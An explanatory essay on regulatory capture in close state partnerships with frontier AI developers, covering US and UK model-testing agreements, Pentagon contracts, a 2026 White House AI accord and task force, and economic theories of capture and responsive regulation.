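# Regulatory capture in close state partnerships with frontier AI developers

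## What regulatory capture is, and how closely governments now work with AI developers

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the idea in 1971, arguing that established firms often want regulation because licenses and similar hurdles keep new competitors out. Later scholars extended the idea to include industries that win weak rules or none at all.

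The worry now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The US and British governments test these companies' models before release. The Pentagon has agreed to run several of the models on its classified networks, and the US president and the companies' leaders have signed a safety pledge. Such dealings can grow into a close partnership, a standing arrangement in which a state and a developer share staff, information, systems or aims while the company stays private.

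People who follow these arrangements disagree about what the danger is. Some expect officials who deal with a company every day to end up serving its interests. Others answer that officials who keep their distance will never know enough to hold any company in check. Some critics think safety rules themselves protect the largest developers from competition, while others fear that the state will gain too much power over the companies.

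### Outcome and cause

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and is caused by industry influence on policymakers. The definition is adapted from earlier work, including that of the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguished a narrow sense, in which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency that controls it, from a broad one, in which special interests influence state action of any kind. Discussions of AI policy have to use the broad sense, because companies can pressure legislatures and the White House as well as agencies, and hardly any agency controls AI developers.

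Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) is the small US Commerce Department center that tests frontier models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. That is clearly industry influence, but if Congress agreed and the center then tested models more thoroughly, the public would benefit, so it would not be capture.

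Policy can also fail the public without industry influence. In June 2026 some members of Congress tried to authorize a much larger sum for the same center. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a procedural rule stopped them. The rule bars a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. If the public did need a bigger center, the outcome was bad, but the procedural rule explains it. Calling it capture would require evidence that companies had worked to keep the ceiling low.

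Such evidence has to point to a channel. The obvious channels are lobbying and the revolving door, which is the movement of people, in either direction, between an overseer and the industry it oversees. An overseer here is any public body whose job is to check a company, whether or not it has legal powers over it. Other channels leave fewer traces. Information capture means controlling what an overseer knows, or giving it more information than it can assess. Cultural capture works through shared identity, social ties or deference to status, without any exchange of favors.

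### Strong capture, weak capture and the trouble with proof

Carpenter and the historian David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak when industry influence makes regulation do less good than it could, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. It is strong when the public would be better off if the state scrapped the regulation, or replaced both the policy and the agency.

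Suppose honest inspection of a machine would prevent a hundred accidents a year, and inspection by officials friendly to its makers prevents sixty at modest cost. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to fix the inspectorate. If the friendly officials prevent only five, and buyers stop checking for themselves because they trust the inspectors' certificate, the public may be worse off than with no inspectors at all, which would be strong capture. The distinction matters because people often cite capture as a reason to abolish an agency, and only strong capture supports doing that.

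Capture is harder to prove. In his own chapter of the same book, Carpenter asks anyone alleging it to state a view of the public interest that others can contest, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to bring about that shift. In AI policy, even the first step is difficult, because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for regulation, including innovation and preventing harm.

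People can agree on the facts of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 and still disagree about whether it reflects regulatory capture. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorizes any mandatory license or pre-clearance for AI models, and the president is working "hand-in-hand with American industry". Someone who puts the prevention of harm first could see this as under-regulation and suspect that industry influenced it. A follower of Stigler could see the lack of licensing as evidence against capture, because he would expect large incumbents to want a licensing scheme. The two differ on what the public needs, and until they settle that, records of meetings or donations can't show which of them is right. Wei and colleagues themselves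 warned in 2024 against concluding that industry had already captured US policy.

### What capture can mean for a center without powers

CAISI cannot license a model, fine a company or stop a release, but the industry could still gain from influencing which dangers the center tests for, how hard its staff look, and what they publish. It could also gain if the center's findings never reached officials with the power to act on them. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI's own evaluations seem to have had little effect on that decision. CAISI's lack of powers might itself be a result of capture, if companies had lobbied for it and the public needed something stronger.

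The center also depends on the companies' consent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent body, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the models' underlying capabilities. A developer that disliked the results could presumably restrict this valuable access next time, which gives officials a reason to keep it content even if nobody makes a threat.

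Carpenter's distinction between weak and strong capture also applies here. Capture is weak if the center's staff test too gently but still find flaws that companies then fix. It becomes strong if the tests find little, yet legislators and customers take the center's involvement as a sign of safety and ask for nothing more.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The institute is now called CAISSI. The Biden administration founded it in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026.

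On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as well. The agreements allow the center to test models before and after release, and in classified settings. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on unreleased models. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older deals continue under updated memoranda of understanding, renegotiated to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

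All of this is voluntary. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the center had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had not passed a bill to give it any. The June executive order added a plan for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to certain frontier models. The White House finalized that framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

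The center's official tasks can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. Its staff lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. None of this is capture by itself, since the government chose these tasks openly.

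In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work by agreement with developers. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer judges that it has more reach inside government, because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, feeds its findings into regulatory regimes, and has a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing.

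The US and British bodies differ most in funding. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimated that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. CAISSI also had no permanent leader in November 2026, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

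### Defense contracts

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, is a customer of the same companies. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025), though the department may pay much less.

A larger group of companies followed on May 1, 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the companies that will deploy their technology on the department's classified networks. Oracle joined hours after the first announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) quotes the department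 as saying the systems are meant to help with data synthesis, "situational understanding" and decisions in the field. Officials did not disclose what the contracts are worth, according to *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) by WinBuzzer, a small trade outlet.

Anthropic is missing from the May list. It had refused to loosen its limits on surveillance and weapons uses, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The company still kept its testing agreement with the Commerce Department, so a developer can be a partner of one part of the government while in conflict with another.

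A presidential memorandum of June 2026 sets terms for all such purchases. According to the White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must bring in models from several vendors quickly and ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on. The memorandum binds the agencies, so they would have to write such a condition into their contracts for it to bind a developer.

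### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should set up.

The Accord has no legal force, though the president called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The signatories acknowledged that lawmakers might eventually write the measures into law.

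For two months the Accord had no timetable. Administration officials met the six companies on December 3 and set one, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Layer | What each company should have | Date set on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including attempts to get into outside systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
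| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | An independent outsider who assesses the controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without agreed standards to apply. The company also chooses the auditor, and no agency has to approve the choice. The published terms do not require an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its staff, models and records.

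### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced this White House task force on October 4, 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Two of them used to work in the technology business. Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

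Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names two outside participants, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar. Trump promised that the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, but neither outsider represents such a group.

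The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, and must report within 120 days, by February 12, 2027. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Officials expect to leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The president can extend the Force's term or hand its functions to an agency.

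Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord, while Michael builds a system for developers to warn the government early of security incidents. The Force has also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs.

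The Force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late notice of incidents, but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and the charter refers to working "under existing authorities". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress has not authorized the Force. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, expects governance to develop through dialogue with the companies. His models are the commission's and the Federal Reserve's approaches to risk management.

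## The case that closeness leads to capture

People who expect close partnerships to end in capture argue that a company gains a great deal from lenient oversight, while each member of the public loses only a little and rarely notices. This argument does not assume that officials are corrupt. A government can try to correct the imbalance by appointing a supervisor to find out what the company hides, but somebody then has to keep the supervisor honest, and daily contact with the company may make that harder and more expensive.

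### Large gains for a few, small losses for many

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler claimed that industries, as a rule, obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. They want to use the state's power to compel. A government can tax the public to pay for a subsidy, shut newcomers out of a market, hold back rival products or fix prices, and no company can do any of this alone.

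Voters put up with regulation that favors an industry because each of them loses little from it and they don't vote on it directly. One of Stigler's examples was the US limit on oil imports, which he estimated cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. He thought an informed public would have rejected the limit in a direct vote. But citizens choose a representative every few years to decide on hundreds of matters at once, and hardly anyone will study oil quotas to save $25. The refiners had fortunes at stake and followed every detail. A politician who turned down ten such industries would make ten well-funded enemies and gain little support from voters in return.

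Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. All three factors had the effect he expected, and together they accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains between them.

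Stigler's second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave weaker results. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". The result for veterinarians still fits his view that customers who can organize will resist licensing. Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later.

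This is thin support for a claim about regulation in general. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. But the worry about AI depends only on a narrower claim, that opposition will be weak where the losses are small and spread over many people. A developer that gets through a lenient test might release its model a month earlier or skip an expensive repair, and it keeps the whole gain. Everyone else bears a slightly higher risk of, say, a cyberattack, and most of them will never hear of the test. Stigler also conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more into political campaigns, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

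Economists of Stigler's day often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, for favoring them. Stigler thought this made as much sense as denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that better commissioners would not help unless somebody changed the commission's political support and stopped rewarding its members for their services to the railroads. If he was right, hiring more principled staff at an AI testing center would not help much either.

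All this explains why companies seek favors and often get them, but not why closeness should make matters worse, which Stigler did not set out to explain. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. To see what closeness could change, we have to look at the official who deals with the firm on the government's behalf.

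### A supervisor who can keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988; final version published in 1991), models that official as a supervisor between a government and a firm. The government sets the firm's terms but doesn't know everything the firm knows about itself. The supervisor sometimes learns what the firm hides and can either report it or keep quiet. The firm profits from its secret for as long as the government stays ignorant, so it has a reason to reward the supervisor for keeping quiet.

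Suppose a developer's model has a serious flaw, and hiding it is worth 100 to the company. If the supervisor finds the flaw, the company would spend up to 100 to keep the supervisor quiet. It can't simply hand over cash, so it has to use indirect favors, such as a future job or a flattering invitation, which usually cost the company more than they are worth to the supervisor. If each unit of benefit to the supervisor costs the company 2, spending 100 provides only 50 units of benefit. The government can therefore secure an honest report by making it worth at least 50 to the supervisor, whether through money, a promotion, or a reputation for catching dangerous flaws.

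The smallest reward that keeps the official honest is therefore the value of his silence to the company divided by the company's cost of delivering one unit of benefit to him. People who fear close partnerships think that closeness lowers this cost. A company that works with an official every week learns what he wants, he learns whether he can trust its promises, and their meetings don't look suspicious. If the cost falls from 2 to 1.25, the same 100 buys 80 units of benefit instead of 50. The government then has to offer at least 60 percent more to keep him honest, even though neither the flaw nor his character has changed.

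Other theorists have given reasons why contact might have this effect. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, compare a hidden payment with the promise of a well-paid job later. The firm may prefer to offer the job because hiring is public. Every official can see that the firm rewards lenient regulators, so each can count on the same treatment without an explicit promise. *Corporations and regulators*, a game theory paper, reaches the more general conclusion that communication between the two sides enables them to collude and split the profits. These results describe what self-interested people would do under stated assumptions, and don't show how many officials behave this way.

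An obvious reply is that a close supervisor will also find more flaws. Suppose, in the example, that a distant supervisor finds the flaw 20 percent of the time and a close one 60 percent, and that the government pays the reward only when it gets a report. The government's average gain is then the chance of discovery multiplied by the difference between what the knowledge is worth to it and what the report costs.

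| | Distant supervisor | Close supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company of one unit of benefit to the supervisor | 2 | 1.25 |
| Smallest reward that secures an honest report | 50 | 80 |
| Chance that the supervisor finds the flaw | 20% | 60% |
| Government's average gain if knowing is worth 70 to it | 4 | 0 |
| Government's average gain if knowing is worth 150 to it | 20 | 42 |

If knowing about the flaw is worth only 70 to the government, it won't pay 80 for the report, so the close supervisor finds three times as many flaws but reports none of them. If the knowledge is worth 150, the government pays, and closeness is the better arrangement. The argument against closeness is therefore strongest when a government does not much want to hear bad news, perhaps because it has already promised the public that the product is coming.

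The first result in the published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), is that a government should reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. In the example, if the value of silence falls from 100 to 62.5, a reward of 50 is enough again, even for the close supervisor, so the government doesn't have to pay more. Laffont and Tirole were thinking of regulated firms with hidden costs, where the government can let the firm keep a smaller share of whatever it saves. This makes secrets less profitable but also gives the firm less reason to cut costs. With AI models, the government could have several independent teams test the same model, so that the silence of any one of them would be worth less. But the developer would have to open its model to more outsiders, and someone would have to pay for the extra tests.

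Laffont and Tirole also disagree with Stigler about who wins. In *The politics of government decision-making*, they conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. They reject the simple market view of political favors, in which the group willing to pay the most gets its way. One explanation is that a company with a secret needs only the supervisor's silence, which is easy to give and hard to detect, while silence doesn't help a consumer group that would gain from disclosure.

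The gap in knowledge is wide in frontier AI, where CAISI depends on developers' consent for its best access. If its staff leave a worrying result out of a report, hardly anyone outside the company could notice.

### Capture without a bargain

In the argument so far, the supervisor knows about the flaw and hides it. Capture can also happen when the supervisor is honest, and rewarding honest reporting does not help in that case.

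One way closeness can lead to capture is through information. The law professor Wendy Wagner developed the theory of information capture in 2010 for ordinary rulemaking, where US agencies have to consider comments from outsiders. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her theory that regulated parties gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. An agency with a small staff can't check everything. Groups with less money can't keep up either and drop out of the discussion, and the agency ends up working from the industry's account of the problem.

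Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited. If companies were burying officials in technical material, their comments should cite a lot of it, but at equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

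This counts against one version of the theory. But citations are only a rough measure of how much technical material an official has to digest, and written comments are probably not the most important channel in a close partnership. A testing center gets its information from the developer, through meetings, documents and model access closed to outsiders, and has no competing comments from universities to weigh against the company's. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar danger, in which officials rely on feedback they have invited from industry at the expense of their own research.

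A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who once worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave Congress both useful information and points that suited the company. The problem is difficult because the staffer wanted their expertise and could not easily have had it without the company's points.

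Closeness can also lead to cultural capture, which the law professor James Kwak described in a 2014 chapter on the financial crisis. He wanted to explain why financial regulators had come to share the banks' outlook before 2008, despite little sign of bribery. He argued that officials tend to side with members of their own group, defer to people of higher standing, and listen more readily to people they know and expect to meet again. These influences matter most when the evidence is unclear, because officials then have to decide whom to believe.

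In the earlier example, cultural capture would mean that the supervisor finds the flaw but sincerely thinks it is minor, because the company's engineers, whom he likes and respects, have told him that every model behaves this way. He would report a problem he thought was serious, so doubling his reward wouldn't change his report. Banning him from taking a job with the company wouldn't change it either, because he doesn't want a job there.

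More contact creates more opportunities for all three influences, so cultural capture is perhaps the most worrying possibility for a close partnership. It is also the easiest form of capture to allege without evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether an official agrees with a company because its engineers are charming or because they are right. The technology careers of two of the Super Intelligence Force's vice chairs are evidence of a shared background, but not of a harmful decision that it helps to explain.

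### What researchers have found in AI policy

Two groups of researchers have studied how the AI industry influences policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 expert interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and the others were with people from universities, research organizations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviewees worked in Britain or the EU. The researchers contacted nobody then employed by a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked whether anything was missing and which channels mattered most at the time.

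Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms. Companies can do this, for example, by holding workshops on the risks of AI or by publishing voluntary commitments that later become the starting point for rules. Experts mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, in 13 interviews, and industry influence on academic research in ten. In nine, they mentioned what the researchers call information management, which mostly means withholding information. One expert gave the example of OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

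Only one expert brought up information overload, the form of information capture that Wagner had stressed. This fits what Tran and colleagues later found in public comments. The answers on cultural capture were mixed. Seven experts worried about status, and one of them spoke of elected officials who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance.

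Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. When they described what capture would look like, a majority feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors. They answered before any government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for such systems, and before the US testing center had signed its first agreements with developers. So they could say little about what happens when an overseer and a company work together for years.

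The sample was also small and not random. Interviewees treated agenda-setting as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, after the interviewer had put it on a list. That count does not show that agenda-setting changed any policies, or that it changed more of them than lobbying did.

Birhane and colleagues worked from news reports instead. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss articles on AI regulation and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. The list includes lobbying, political donations, speculative studies and retaliation against whistleblowers. The researchers then applied it to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from the experts' own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people independently marked the mechanisms they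 saw in each article.

They found 249 instances, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Forty-nine articles also contained a narrative that served to justify the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation. In eight articles, officials repeated the industry's framing and appealed to competitiveness. This finding is the closest to cultural capture, though the officials may have held the same opinion before any company spoke to them.

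The figure of 249 depends partly on the readers' judgment. The two readers of each article at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and left out any instance on which they could not agree. This was reasonable, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 percent of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

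Some of the instances would not count as capture under the definition used here. One of the most common categories covers companies that ignore existing laws, including those on copyright and privacy, or interpret them in a self-serving way. A company can break copyright law without influencing policymakers. Birhane and colleagues include such cases because they think repeated violations weaken enforcement. That may be true, but showing capture would require evidence that officials gave way. The researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but their count alone cannot support that conclusion.

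Neither group tried to show that the industry's influence changed a policy, and neither had a way to do so. Interviews record what experts believe and news articles record what reporters noticed, so both are likely to miss a test result that an official quietly dropped. Most importantly for close partnerships, neither group compared close oversight with distant oversight, and companies lobby, donate and set agendas under both. To find out what closeness adds, researchers would need to compare overseers who work more or less closely with the firms they check, or a single overseer before and after it moved closer, and see whether decisions shifted in the industry's favor.

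## The case that closeness can make oversight better

People who defend closeness expect such comparisons to favor close overseers, provided that they can also punish. An official who works with a company hears things its staff would not tell an opponent, and can accept a better solution than the one in the rulebook. The best-known theory of this kind is responsive regulation, in which regulators start with persuasion and move to penalties only when a firm does not cooperate. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) supports it with game theory and Braithwaite's field research in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes.

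### The enforcement game

The game comes from the political scientist John Scholz. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) starts from the familiar complaint that no rule suits every factory. An inspector who enforces each rule to the letter may make a firm pay for changes that achieve little, and may miss a danger that no rule covers. One California manufacturer saved millions of dollars by convincing its local air pollution agency that a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber the law required.

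In each round of the game, a firm chooses whether to comply or evade. The agency chooses whether to persuade, by inspecting lightly and overlooking technical violations, or to punish, by enforcing every rule strictly. Each chooses before learning the other's choice. The table shows how much the firm reduces its pollution in a year, which is what the agency cares about, and the firm's costs for that year.

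| | Agency persuades | Agency punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Scholz took the figures for cooperation and for open conflict loosely from two California cases, and invented the other two pairs.

If the game lasts only one round, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by punishing. So the firm evades, the agency punishes, and after a legal battle they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. If they had cooperated, they would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

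Most agencies deal with the same firms for years, though, and can respond to what a firm did last time. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, starting with persuasion and then punishing only if the firm evaded in the previous round. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in every later one, while a firm that always complies pays $2 million each time. Complying therefore costs the firm an extra $1 million in the first round but saves it $1 million in every round after that.

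Whether the firm accepts that trade depends on how much it values the future. Scholz uses a number, w, for what a dollar in the next round is worth to the firm now, allowing for the chance that there won't be a next round. In millions of dollars, always complying costs a total of 2/(1 − w) and always evading costs 1 + 3w/(1 − w), so compliance is cheaper when w is above 0.5. Scholz put w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company. At that value, always complying costs $10 million and always evading costs $13 million. Alternating between evading and complying costs about $11.7 million.

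If w falls to 0.3, a firm does better by evading than by complying. This could happen if the firm is nearly bankrupt or doubts the agency will survive. CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and a developer that expects the center to disappear has less reason to make sacrifices to keep its good opinion.

The agency also has to find out, by the end of each round, whether the firm evaded. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that regulators often lack this knowledge, but they think a friendly inspector is more likely to get it. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse take the inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and then show the inspector the spot and the files that proved the neglect. Inspectors who behaved like police officers learned little. The informants wanted the problem fixed, but some also hoped that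 their help would protect them from punishment. They had this second motive only if the agency sometimes punished people.

### Persuasion backed by a threat

The firm in Scholz's model cares only about money, but the managers Braithwaite met could be greedy one month and conscientious the next. Some nursing homes agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted. Their managers said they did so because it was the law or was best for the residents.

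An agency that treats such people as criminals can destroy their goodwill. They look for loopholes, the agency responds with narrower rules, and both sides spend their time on the wording of the rules instead of on the danger. Punishment also takes a lot of resources, and a mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI.

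Persuasion alone doesn't work either, because some firms will exploit it. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, reckoned that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5 percent.

Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a pyramid of penalties. An agency begins at the bottom with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes fines, prosecutes, suspends the firm's license and finally revokes it. A firm that starts to cooperate moves back down. The steps in between matter because firms don't believe a threat out of proportion to the offense. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it over a minor breach, and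 the station's managers know this. The steps also make stalling expensive. Without them, a firm can save money by negotiating for as long as possible and complying only at the end.

The penalties at the top of the pyramid are meant to make persuasion work at the bottom. According to the theory, the harsher the final penalty, the less often an agency will need it, because firms will settle earlier. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague found some agencies that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but they concede that the study couldn't measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. This is a serious gap, because an agency that rarely uses its powers may have frightened firms into obeying, or it may have given up on enforcement.

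Supporters have since tried to fill the gap. The *Responsive regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists later applications and more than 100 working papers from a center that studies tax compliance. Many of the papers rely on qualitative evaluations, which are better at showing how officials and taxpayers dealt with each other than at showing what would have happened under a different strategy.

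The American system for frontier AI relies on persuasion at one end and something close to a maximum penalty at the other, with few steps between them. CAISI can only persuade. The Commerce Department can block a model with export controls, but CAISI's tests seem to have counted for little when it did so in 2026. Tit for tat works only if the penalty follows evasion and ends when the firm cooperates. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how its models could be used, not over any failure to report a danger. Other developers could conclude from this that they should fear the government, but not that being open with its testers will protect them.

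### The same conditions help capture

Ayres and Braithwaite raise a strong objection to their own theory. In the Australian study, agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Scholz's game can explain this pattern, since repeated contact makes cooperation worthwhile, but someone who suspects capture would have predicted it too.

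Repeated contact lets an official and a company find out whether they can trust each other, and a corrupt bargain needs trust as much as an honest one does. This is why people looking for corruption in a police force start with the squads that deal with illegal gambling and prostitution rather than the detectives who chase burglars. The standard remedies are to rotate inspectors, limit their discretion, or give one agency several industries to oversee, but all of these make honest cooperation harder too.

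Ayres and Braithwaite separate good closeness from bad by modeling capture as sympathy, so that a captured agency cares partly about the firm's payoff as well as the public's. Suppose the agency and the firm each get 4 if they cooperate and 2 if they fight. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the victim gets 0. An agency that cares only about its own payoff will be tempted to harass a firm that complies, because 5 is more than 4. Once it puts more than 20 percent of its weight on the firm's payoff, it prefers to cooperate with that firm. Above 40 percent, it would rather let a firm evade than fight it. Between 20 and 40 percent, the agency cooperates with firms that comply and still fights those that evade.

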